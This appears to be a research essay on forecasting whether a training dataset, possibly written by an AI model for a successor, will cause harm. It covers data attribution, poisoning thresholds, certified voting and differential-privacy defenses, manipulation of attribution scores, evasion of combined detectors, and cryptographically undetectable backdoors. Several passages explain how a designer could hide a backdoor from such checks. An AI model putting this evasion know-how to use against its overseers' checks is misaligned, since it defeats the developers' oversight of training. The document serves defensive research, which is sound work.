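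The forecaster could reserve some of its checks for open-ended searches for new kinds of harm. In the original example, it could spare only about 7% of them before detection of A and B fell below one third, unless the searches also caught some A and B. A check that responds to many kinds of harm is much more valuable here than another specialized one. A proxy run may be such a check, since it can show the effect of data that nobody has classified if the proxy learns the behavior and the test questions reveal it.

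## Retraining on subsets and certified limits on poisoned data

A forecaster with enough compute for many proxy runs can train each one on a different random part of the dataset and compare the results to see which examples contribute to a behavior. Splitting a dataset also makes it possible to prove that a limited number of examples can't change an outcome. Such a proof is called a certificate. Certificates are the closest thing machine learning has to a sound forecast, but most apply to a different kind of model from the one a developer usually trains.

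### Fitting a formula to many runs

Datamodels, the formulas that predict a model's behavior from which data it trained on, come from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*. They pick one test item, train a model on a random subset S of the training data, record how the model does on that item, and repeat. They then fit

g(S) = θ₀ + Σ_{i in S} θ_i

where θ_i is the estimated contribution of example i. The fitting procedure sets most contributions to zero, because most examples should have no bearing on any one test item.

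Their main test used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the photographs, and measured how far the score for the correct class exceeded the highest score for a wrong one. Although the formula only adds, its predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the average result of 100 networks. At 17 seconds per network, the training took about 59 days of GPU time, but the same networks could be used for every test photograph.

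Ilyas and colleagues also removed groups of 10 to 1,280 photographs chosen by several rules, most of them meant to find the examples that mattered most for a given test item. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98. So the formula also works for some subsets that are far from random, although nobody chose them to make it fail.

The same formulas showed that ordinary predictions are fragile. For about half of the test photographs, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training photographs (0.5% of the total) could cause a misclassification. For a fifth of them, removing 40 was enough. Mislabeling was more effective than removal. For half of the test photographs, 35 wrong labels could change the prediction. A certificate for ordinary training on this dataset therefore could not cover more than a few dozen altered photographs for a typical prediction.

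### Following one run backwards

Nobody can train 300,000 large language models, so later methods work out the contributions from a single run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training example a weight w_i that multiplies its loss. A weight of 1 is normal, and a weight of 0 removes the example. If f(w) is the measured behavior after training with these weights, then

f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ_i (w_i − 1) ∂f/∂w_i

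Influence functions use the Hessian to estimate the derivative ∂f/∂w_i. MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. The seed stays fixed, so the original and retrained models differ only because of their data.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, the rank correlation between their predictions and the results of retraining was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma.

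The exact calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training and must be repeated for every test question. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to cover 500 questions with fewer backward passes. Their method, SPELL, measures well-chosen combinations of questions and estimates the individual results from them. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual results of retraining for a photograph classifier and for a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories.

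| Method | Backward passes | Photographs, 1% removed | Photographs, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The savings greatly reduce accuracy. But a forecaster may need only an average, such as the overall rate of harmful answers. One backward pass can measure any fixed combination of questions, including their average, so the exact method may then be feasible.

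A larger drawback is that the forecaster must train on the data first. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a method whose first phase may use about as much computation as training the model. The second phase then quickly predicts how the model would behave if any chosen part of its data were removed. These predictions are useful for deciding what to remove after a bad run or a proxy run, but not for deciding whether to start the target run.

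The approximation also gets worse as more data is removed, and it requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Some harms appear suddenly once the data contains enough examples of a certain kind, and a method based on small changes predicts those harms poorly.

### Harm with a minimum dose

A forecaster could save computation by training on a random 10% of the dataset and assuming the full dataset would have a similar effect. This would work if harm depended on the share of harmful examples, because a random sample has about the same share as the whole.

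In the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining data, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

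If a dataset contains k poisoned documents, a random sample of a fraction α of the dataset contains αk of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(kα(1 − α)). For k = 250 and α = 0.1, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is about 5. The chance that a sample contains 100 or more is less than one in 10³⁰. A forecaster could train on a thousand such samples and never see the backdoor. A datamodel fitted to those runs would give every poisoned document a contribution near zero and wrongly predict that training on the full dataset produces no backdoor.

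The sample would have to be over 40% of the dataset to contain more than 100 of the poisoned documents on average, and even that might be too few, since the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 250. A designer who uses only as many examples as the harm requires can therefore keep the harm from appearing when a model is retrained on any small subsample.

Later fine-tuning experiments also found thresholds, but at very different levels.

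| Study | Model size (parameters) | Poisoned examples needed | Average number in a 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues (pretraining) | 0.6 to 13 billion | 101 to 250 | 10 to 25 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) | 1 to 8 billion | about 50 | 5 |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) | 1.5 billion | 23 | 2 |
| Same study | 7 billion | 15 or fewer | 1 or 2 |
| *SilentCall* (2026) | 4 billion | 750 to 1,000 | 75 to 100 |

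The studies used different behaviors and definitions of success, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the results vary enough that a forecaster can't rely on one safe number. The share of poisoned examples can also matter little. Among the 161 runs in *SilentCall*, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data.

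The two LoRA results suggest that a small proxy could also miss a backdoor, even if it trained on the whole dataset. If the larger model reliably learns the backdoor from 15 examples and the smaller one needs 23, a dataset with 18 could look safe in the smaller model and still backdoor the larger one. Souly and colleagues found no such difference between model sizes in pretraining.

The forecaster could train on the 10% sample ten times, for a total of 250 exposures to its 25 poisoned documents. This might work, but only if repeating a document has nearly the same effect as adding a new one. The forecaster could also group similar examples, or examples from one source, instead of sampling at random. One group might then contain the full dose. A designer who expects this can vary the examples and spread them over several sources.

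### A vote among separate models

The dilution that hides a backdoor from a forecaster can also protect a model. If a developer trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, each model gets only a fraction of the poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certificate. Their method works as follows:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of k parts.
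2. The developer trains one model on each part, in a fixed order and with a fixed seed.
3. For each input, the models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The part an example is assigned to depends only on its content, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and at most one model changes its vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up.

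Let n₁ be the leader's votes and n₂ the runner-up's. After ρ insertions or deletions, the leader still has at least n₁ − ρ votes and the runner-up has at most n₂ + ρ. The result therefore can't change if

n₁ − ρ > n₂ + ρ, or ρ < (n₁ − n₂)/2

Suppose 250 models vote on whether to refuse a request, and 180 refuse while 70 comply. After any 54 insertions or deletions, the vote would still be at least 126 to 124 in favor of refusing. With 55 changes, the vote could be tied at 125 each, and the result would depend on the rule for ties. Replacing an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the certificate covers 27 replaced examples.

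This proof assumes nothing about what the altered examples contain or how much the designer knows. The designer may know the hash function, the seeds and the training code, and may have used them to find the most damaging examples possible. The method doesn't need secrets because its guarantee covers every change in the allowed set. It also sorts the examples in each part before training, so a designer who controls only their order can't affect the result.

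The data also does not have to be clean to begin with. If a contractor supplied 50 of the examples, removing them would be 50 deletions, so the 180-to-70 vote proves that the refusal would have been the same without the contractor's examples.

The certificate also covers backdoors. It applies to an input with a trigger, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The developer can calculate the certificate for each input as it arrives, but a forecaster who wants certificates before deployment has to guess which inputs to try.

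Certifying against more changes lowers accuracy, because the data must be split into more parts and each model trains on less of it. With k parts, a certificate can cover at most about k/2 changes. Dividing CIFAR-10 into 250 parts would leave 200 photographs for each model. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions for handwritten digits, but only 20 for traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10.

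### Random and overlapping parts

In bagging, an older way of combining models, each model trains on its own random sample of the whole dataset. Suppose a designer replaces 20 of 50,000 examples, and each model trains on 500 random draws. The chance that a sample contains none of the 20 is

(1 − 20/50,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

At most about 18% of the votes can then change on average, so an answer that leads by more than 36 percentage points is safe. The developer can only estimate these percentages from a limited number of models, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. As with shuffling, the developer has to draw the subsets after the data is final.

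*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines bagging with random noise in the examples, labels and test inputs. Its certificate assumes a limit on both the number of altered examples and how much each one changes. This helps when a designer can only make slight changes to an image, but it's harder to apply when the designer writes new text.

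*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) avoids random sampling but lets the models' training sets overlap. In its simplest example, each part of the data is used to train two neighboring models. Changing one part can then affect two votes, but the designer can't pick those two freely. If one of the models already votes for the runner-up, the designer gains nothing by changing its vote. The winning prediction can therefore stay the same after more changes than the simple count for separate parts would allow, though the developer has to train more models.

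### How good a certificate can be

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that would apply to every defense of this kind. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a test item right, no defense using N training examples could tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones.

One argument for the conjecture compares two possible worlds that call for different answers but whose data differs in only 1% of examples. A learner needs about n = 100 examples to tell them apart. A designer who can alter 1% of the training set can make the two worlds look identical. In a training set of N = 10,000 examples, that takes about 100 changes, which equals N/n.

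If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defense. The developer can give each model the n examples it needs, which allows N/n models, and the outcome of a nearly unanimous vote then stays the same even if changes to the data affect almost half of the models. Better certificates would require models that learn from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi added altered copies of the training images, which doubled the number of changes they could certify on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

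The conjecture has been proved for a few simple tasks. In one, a model has to memorize unrelated answers to m equally common questions. It needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a given question, so for a dataset of N examples the limit is N/m, the average number of times each question appears. To change the answer to one question, a designer only has to outnumber the honest examples of it. If a dataset has only ten examples on some rare subject, no defense can tolerate much more than ten poisoned ones there, however large the dataset is.

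The conjecture describes how the tolerable number grows, not its exact value, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that it remains unproven outside such special cases. Chornomaz and colleagues proved a related limit in general. Their randomized learner keeps its extra error to about the square root of the product of the poisoned share and a measure of the classifiers' flexibility, and they showed that no learner can do much better in the worst case. If the flexibility measure is 10 and the designer controls 0.1% of the data, the extra error is about 10%, ignoring constants.

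### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy, which can make a forecaster's secrets last longer, also limits what a few training examples can do. A developer can train a model privately by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every step. Each changed example then multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so for k changes

Pr[outcome after k changes] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[outcome without them]

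With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, the factor is e², or about 7.39. If training on the clean data would produce a harmful model 0.1% of the time, training on the altered data would do so less than 0.74% of the time. The small probability δ also accumulates with each change, but at δ = 10⁻⁶ the 20 changes raise this limit by only about 0.006 percentage points.

In one respect, this bound is much closer to a forecast than a vote is, because the outcome can be any property of the whole model, such as having a backdoor that nobody has thought to test for. If B is the measured behavior, the bound applies directly to the chance that B exceeds the threshold for harm.

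But this protection weakens quickly as the number of changes grows. With 50 changes the bound rises from 0.74% to about 15%, and with 70 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Keeping the factor at 7.39 for the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues would require an ε of 0.008, and therefore far more noise. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) accordingly describes differential privacy as giving statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings.

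The developer also needs evidence that clean data produces a harmful model less than 0.1% of the time. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 runs on clean data with no harmful result, and the developer would have to be able to recognize harm in any of them. The bound also assumes that the designer doesn't control the seed, which determines the noise.

According to Rose and Oprea, the first certificates of this kind, from 2019, covered a model's overall accuracy, and later ones cover individual predictions. Work from 2026 makes them easier to compute for standard private training.

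### What has been certified for language models

Certificates are harder to obtain for language models, which produce a sequence of tokens instead of one label. Poisoned data that changes the first token of an answer can change everything after it. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting a sentence with "To" instead of "You".

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish stability from validity. An answer is stable if a given number of altered examples can't change it, and valid if they can't turn it into a particular harmful answer. Suppose 100 models give 60 votes to answer A, 30 to B and 10 to a harmful answer C. Moving 16 votes from A to B makes B win. Making C win requires moving at least 26 votes, which leaves A with 34, B with 30 and C with 36. The guarantee against the harmful answer is therefore stronger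 than the guarantee against any change.

In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts, trained a model on each, and had the models vote. For the median request, someone would have to alter at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call, close to the maximum for 500 voters. The answers were very stable, but the vote was right only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Each answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

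The results were much weaker for preference tuning, which is closer to the behaviors that worry safety researchers. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 versions of each of three small models on separate parts of a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. With 20 models voting, no certificate can cover more than nine changes. At nine changes, simple voting could certify the first token of an answer for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A second vote between the two leading tokens raised the range to 42% to 62%, but the certified part of an answer was only about one token long on average.

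Validity was again easier to certify. At nine changes, the method ruled out the chosen unsafe first token for 26% to 55% of prompts. The figure rose above 90% with a collective certificate, which considers 100 prompts together, because one limited set of altered examples has to affect all of them. The collective result is good protection against a general loss of safety, but it's less reassuring if the designer cares about a single prompt.

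Voting often works better than its certificate guarantees. In tests of a known attack that altered 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models but less than 6% of the time against voting models. Nobody had adapted the attack to voting, though, so these figures measure how well voting resists an ordinary attack rather than the worst one.

These certificates cover only the data from fine-tuning or preference tuning. The voting models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could make them all vote the same way, giving the backdoored output the strongest possible certificate.

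Most certificates also assume that the designer chooses all the data at once. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers a designer who watches the model learn and adapts the next examples. Ghitu and Wicker describe applications to learning from human feedback. An adaptive designer is closer to an AI system that supplies data throughout a training run.

### Certificates as a template for forecasts

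A forecaster could use a rule modeled on a certificate, approving a dataset only if the designer supplied at most m examples and no m changes to the data could alter the answers to a list of important questions. The designer's examples could not then have caused a harmful answer to any of those questions. But this guarantee applies to the models that vote, and a developer normally wants one model trained on all the data.

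The guarantee doesn't carry over to a single model trained on the whole corpus. If a pretraining corpus with 250 poisoned documents is divided into 600 parts and one model is trained on each, the documents can affect at most 250 models. If all 600 would have given the same normal answer without the documents, at least 350 still do, so that answer wins the vote. A single model trained on the whole corpus has all 250 documents in its training data and, going by the results of Souly and colleagues, learns the backdoor.

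The developer also couldn't use the vote instead, because each part would contain too little text to train a comparable model. The 13-billion-parameter model in those experiments trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting them into 600 parts would leave around 430 million tokens in each, enough for a model with only about 22 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

A developer could try to replace the voting models with a single model trained on their voted answers to a fixed list of clean prompts. If every answer were certified against m changes, removing the designer's m examples would leave the answers unchanged, and training with the same seed would produce the same model. But this requires certifying every answer in full, and certificates for preference tuning have so far covered only one or two tokens at nine changes. Dropping the uncertified prompts wouldn't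 solve the problem, because the designer's data could then influence which prompts remained.

Certificates for a single model exist for simple learners. Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how many labels must change before a linear classifier that fits all its training data could give a chosen wrong answer. They divide the data into parts, find the smallest number of changes needed in each, and add these numbers. Rose and Oprea explain that *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* covers neural networks by bounding the effect on training of every allowed change to the data. These bounds must include every model the altered data could produce, so they tend to loosen with each training step.

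A forecaster who refuses whenever an answer is uncertified will also raise many false alarms. In the preference-tuning experiment, simple voting would have left 54% to 90% of prompts without a stability certificate at nine changes, even if the data was harmless. A certified answer may still be harmful, because the proof only shows that the designer's examples didn't decide it, and the rest of the data could be responsible.

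The most basic requirement is a limit on m, so the developer must know which examples the designer supplied and cap their number. If the designer selects data from a trusted pool and someone else would have picked mostly different examples, nearly every example counts as a change.

When the designer wrote the whole dataset, there is no clean version for a certificate to refer to. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote or assembled all of the roughly 2,400 examples in its best dataset for improving Opus 4.8. If models trained on separate parts of that dataset took a vote, every one of them would have learned only from examples Sonnet 5 had chosen. Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the bound for 2,400 changed examples would allow the probability of harm to rise by a factor of up to e²⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴.

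## Combining several attribution methods

When the designer wrote the whole dataset, certificates offer no protection, and the forecaster has to rely on estimates such as influence scores and proxy runs. Each of these methods can miss problems, but a problem that one misses may be detected by another, so a forecaster could run several and reject the dataset if any of them detects a problem.

### Misses and false alarms

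Suppose each of five methods misses 10% of harmful datasets. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same dataset is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. This is a huge improvement, but it depends almost entirely on the independence. Suppose instead that 1% of harmful datasets have some property that hides them from all five methods. Each method can still miss 10% overall, but together they now miss about 1%, a thousand times as many as before. A designer who finds the property can get past all five every time, and neither a sixth method with the same blind spot nor a secret choice among the methods would help.

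Combining methods also adds to the false alarms. If each method independently refuses 5% of harmless datasets, at least one of the five will object to

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226,

or about 23% of them. To get back to 5%, the forecaster could raise every method's threshold until each refuses only about 1% of harmless datasets, but each would then miss more harmful ones. The forecaster could also require two objections. This cuts false alarms to 2.3% and, if misses are independent, raises the combined miss rate to only about 1 in 2,200. But the designer then has to fool only four of the five methods.

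If all five methods flag the same harmless datasets, the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. But methods that share false alarms probably also miss the same harmful datasets.

### Manipulating attribution scores

Some researchers have proposed paying data providers according to attribution scores, which would give providers a reason to inflate their scores. Most experiments on manipulation study this situation.

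*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a data provider whose pay depends on how often its examples rank among the 100 most influential for a test item. The provider can make small changes to its own examples but can't see the other training data or the attribution scores. In one experiment, the provider supplied about 1% of the training images, and its share of the credit rose from 1% to 6.3%. Across all the experiments, manipulation raised the provider's share to roughly two to six times the original. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

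One of the two methods matters especially for combined forecasts. It tuned the changes to the images on a very simple comparison of gradients, but the altered images also gained credit under three more elaborate attribution methods: influence functions, TRAK and Data Shapley, which values an example by its average contribution to many subsets of the data.

In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) found a similar overlap. A memorization score measures how much more likely a model is to label an example correctly if it trained on that example. They altered images without knowing which version of the score the evaluator would use. The changes raised the original score, which they estimated by retraining 100 models, and three fast approximations of it. In one test on handwritten digits, the original score rose by 0.62 from an average of 0.01. But anyone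 who looked at the altered images would have noticed the distortion.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, changed the model instead of the data. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on features from a pretrained image network. Someone who controlled the training picked a training image and tried to make it the most influential one. This worked for 64% to 88% of images, depending on the dataset, and reduced accuracy by at most 3%. They also proved that, for some examples, no choice of model can manipulate the scores. A designer who supplies only data can't manipulate scores this way. The method becomes relevant if the designer also supplies the base model on which the forecaster computes the scores, since an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change.

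In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied ten participants who jointly train an image classifier by sending updates to a server, which divides the credit among the participants. The participant with the least credit manipulated its updates and rose from tenth place to between second and seventh in nine experiments. The classifier's accuracy never fell by more than 4.4 percentage points, and sometimes it rose. A second way of dividing the credit, based on leaving out one participant at a time, also favored the manipulator. A standard filter for unusual updates was worse than random guessing at identifying the manipulator.

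Some of that credit may have been deserved, because the participant added synthetic examples of classes missing from its own data. Manipulation methods also don't always work as well in a new setting. When Gao and colleagues adapted the two methods of Wang, Deng and colleagues to this setting, those methods moved a participant from tenth place only to sixth or eighth, while the new method moved it to fourth.

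These results come from settings that differ from forecasting a language model's behavior. Nearly all come from image classifiers. The main exception is a small language model that Wang, Deng and colleagues trained on Shakespeare, where the provider's share of the credit rose from 0.35% to 0.92%. The manipulators also wanted higher scores, while a designer with harmful data would usually want lower ones. Inflated scores could still mislead a forecaster who reads only the 100 top-scoring examples, because each inflated example that enters the list pushes another off.

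Language models may also be harder to manipulate this way. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in recent studies, influence estimates can only weakly match the real effects of changing a language model's data. It also reports that an earlier method, which used influence functions to alter training examples, reliably changed behavior only in image models. Influence scores are therefore less useful to both the designer and the forecaster when the model is a language model.

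### Ensembles of weak defenses

Researchers have tried combining weak defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors that other researchers had developed independently, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The average change an attacker had to make to a photograph, on a standard measure of distance, rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for a person to notice.

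They also tested a defense with two parts that were meant to complement each other, one removing small changes to many pixels and the other removing large changes to a few. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy in detecting altered digits from attackers who didn't know about the defense. When He and colleagues attacked it with that knowledge, they got past it with every image they tried. On photographs, fooling the combination took a smaller change than fooling one of its parts alone, 0.60 compared with 0.95.

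More recent ensembles have had similar problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defense that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several randomly altered copies of each image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under a standard set of attacks, but 11% under attacks adapted to the defense. The randomness did not prevent this because an attacker can average over many random draws. The first version of the report overstated the drop in accuracy because a bug let the attacks alter images by more than the agreed limit, so evaluations of defenses also need checking.

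*ATHENA* (2020) offers a more optimistic view, arguing that a large and diverse collection of weak defenses can make up for its members' individual weaknesses, though two or three are unlikely to stop every attacker. *CARE* (2024) found that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble in security applications, but that an ensemble trained against several attacks at once resisted the adaptive ones in its tests.

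The closest case to forecasting is *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a filter for training data. It computes six features of each image and its text, such as whether similar images have similar captions, turns these into five rankings, and looks for examples near the top of several. Across 19 kinds of poisoning, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Averaging the ranks for all six features worked much worse in five of these cases. With the same number of examples removed, the attacks succeeded between 24% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method. An average can hide strong evidence of poisoning in one feature when the evidence from the others is weak.

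Li and colleagues also tested the filter against a designer who knew how it worked. In one case, the share of poison removed fell to 12.67%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. In another, the filter removed only 1% of the poison, but the designer had weakened the attack so much to avoid detection that its success rate without any filter fell from 87% to 8%. This second result is encouraging because a combination of methods can be useful without catching everything, if the designer has to make the attack much less harmful to evade it. But the filter also removed 5% to 20% of the examples from datasets with no poison. All six features also came from the same pretrained networks, so they may share errors.

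### Which methods rest on different evidence

Five methods aren't worth much more than one if they all use the same information. Many gradient methods add up the gradients of all the training examples at one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Call this sum G. Each method k then multiplies G by its own vector:

forecast_k = a_kᵀ G

The vector is the gradient of the behavior, and influence functions also multiply it by the inverse Hessian. None of these methods can distinguish two datasets with the same G. This exact argument doesn't apply to methods that rescale each example's gradient before adding, but they still depend on the same model at the same point in training.

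In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how much 12 attribution methods overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks. The methods used four kinds of evidence: gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's representation of the text, and shared words. For each pair of methods, they tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples the other would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of evidence. When the kinds differed, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used a separate model's representations.

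A low correlation between two methods doesn't prove that they use different evidence. Influence functions had almost no correlation on average with plain gradient methods, but the plain methods still predicted the influence functions' choices well. The test fitted the direction of the relationship separately for each question, so the two rankings could be similar on some questions and roughly reversed on others, and the correlations would cancel out in the average.

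Different kinds of evidence can also lead to the same mistake. Gradients, internal states and the separate model's representations all tended to group safety refusals with unrelated examples, such as statements of a model's knowledge cutoff. A forecaster who saw all three methods agree might wrongly treat this as independent confirmation.

The most useful combination probably includes methods that fail for different reasons.

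| Method | What it examines | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | How the base model responds to each example | Effects that develop over many steps or depend on combinations |
| Proxy run | What another model learns from the data | Effects that need a larger model or a different family |
| Reading the text | What the data visibly expresses | Traits that the text doesn't show |

Reading would have caught the distorted images that all the memorization scores were wrong about, while a proxy run can reveal a preference hidden in lists of numbers. But even these three methods can miss the same things. Number lists that pass on a preference look harmless to a reader and usually have no clear effect on a proxy from a different model family, although nobody designed them to escape either check. Gradient scores and proxy runs also both need a list of behaviors to test for, and if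 they use the same list, they will both miss any behavior that isn't on it.

### Measuring shared misses

The forecaster can measure how often two methods miss the same harmful datasets. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates and p₁₂ the rate at which both miss. The correlation of their misses is

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two methods each miss 10% of harmful datasets, the share that both miss is 1% when their misses are uncorrelated and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

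Ordinary data can give a misleadingly low correlation between two methods' misses, so the forecaster should also use data optimized against one of the methods. Suppose each method misses 10 of 100 ordinary harmful datasets and only one dataset is missed by both, so the correlation, φ, is zero. A test team then revises all 100 datasets until method 1 passes them. If method 2 misses only 10 of the revised datasets, and φ is still zero over all 200, the methods seem to fail independently. If method 2 instead misses 60, φ rises to about 0.47. The calculation has to include the original datasets because φ is undefined when method 1 misses every dataset, as it does in the revised set. The team also has to train on the revised datasets to confirm that they are still harmful, since passing a harmless dataset isn't a miss.

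He and colleagues tested their three detectors this way. Two were classifiers trained to recognize altered images, one from the pixels and the other from a network's inner layers. The third measured how typical an image's internal representation was. The table gives the percentage of images that got past each detector.

| Images made to fool | Got past pixel detector | Got past layer detector | Got past typicality detector |
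|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Layer detector | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Typicality detector | 21 | 18 | 100 |

The typicality detector would catch only 4% of the images made to fool the pixel detector, but the pixel detector would catch 79% of those made to fool the typicality detector. A forecaster who combines two attribution methods should therefore test each one on data made to fool the other.

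Detectors can share a weakness even when few of the images that fool one also fool the others. Most images made to fool the typicality detector failed against the other two, but He and colleagues could still fool all three by optimizing against them together. The forecaster needs to test the combined attribution methods in the same way, because an adaptive designer will treat the combination as a single method.

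### When the methods disagree

Different forecasts from different methods can be a warning sign. If a gradient method and a proxy run usually give similar forecasts on ordinary data, a dataset with an unusually low gradient score and a bad proxy result is worth inspecting. The designer may have optimized it against the gradient method, or it may have an effect that gradients at the base model don't capture. The forecaster first has to learn how much difference is normal, since methods that use different evidence often give different forecasts for harmless data too.

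An adaptive designer can also reduce the disagreement. He and colleagues tested a two-part defense that compares a classifier's answers on an image and on simplified versions of it, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Their altered photographs got past it with an average difference of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for the unaltered photographs. So unusually close agreement can also be a sign of tampering.

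The forecaster can run a more expensive test on datasets where the methods disagree, instead of refusing them all. With five independent methods, about 23% of harmless datasets would need this test. If it has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the forecaster would refuse only about 1.1% of harmless datasets. But if it misses 10% of harmful datasets, the whole procedure also misses about 10%, because nearly every harmful dataset reaches the extra test and its result overrides the earlier ones. The extra test therefore has to be much more reliable than the five methods. It could consist of several full training runs in isolation, but the developer would have to pay for those runs on nearly a quarter of the harmless datasets.

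## Limits from cryptography and computational hardness

A forecaster could obtain the trained model by doing several full training runs in isolation, but would still have to find the inputs on which it misbehaves. Cryptographers have proved that this is infeasible for some models, even for someone who can read every weight. Their proofs concern backdoors planted in the model itself or in the randomness of its training, so they apply only partly to forecasts from training data.

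### What no fast program can tell apart

Two sources of objects are computationally indistinguishable if no program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing in a reasonable time. Suppose a program A receives an object from either source P or source Q and answers 0 or 1. The sources are indistinguishable if every fast program A satisfies

|Pr[A answers 1 on an object from P] − Pr[A answers 1 on an object from Q]| ≤ ν(n)

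Here n is the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. A program counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The bound ν(n) must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n.

For example, P could produce a million bits by tossing a coin, while Q stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits with a good random number generator. The two sources are very different, because Q can produce at most 2¹²⁸ strings and P can produce 2^1,000,000. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed to see whether any produces a given string. At a trillion seeds per second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years.

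Even with all the information, the forecaster may lack the time to use it. This differs from the case where two datasets had the same summary, and the forecaster couldn't tell them apart because the summary left something out.

### Backdoors that leave the data unchanged

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount, without the bank noticing.

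One method uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a signature checker to the finished classifier. The checker treats the minor details of each application as a possible signature on the rest, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the classifier's answer. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier does as well as before on any accuracy test.

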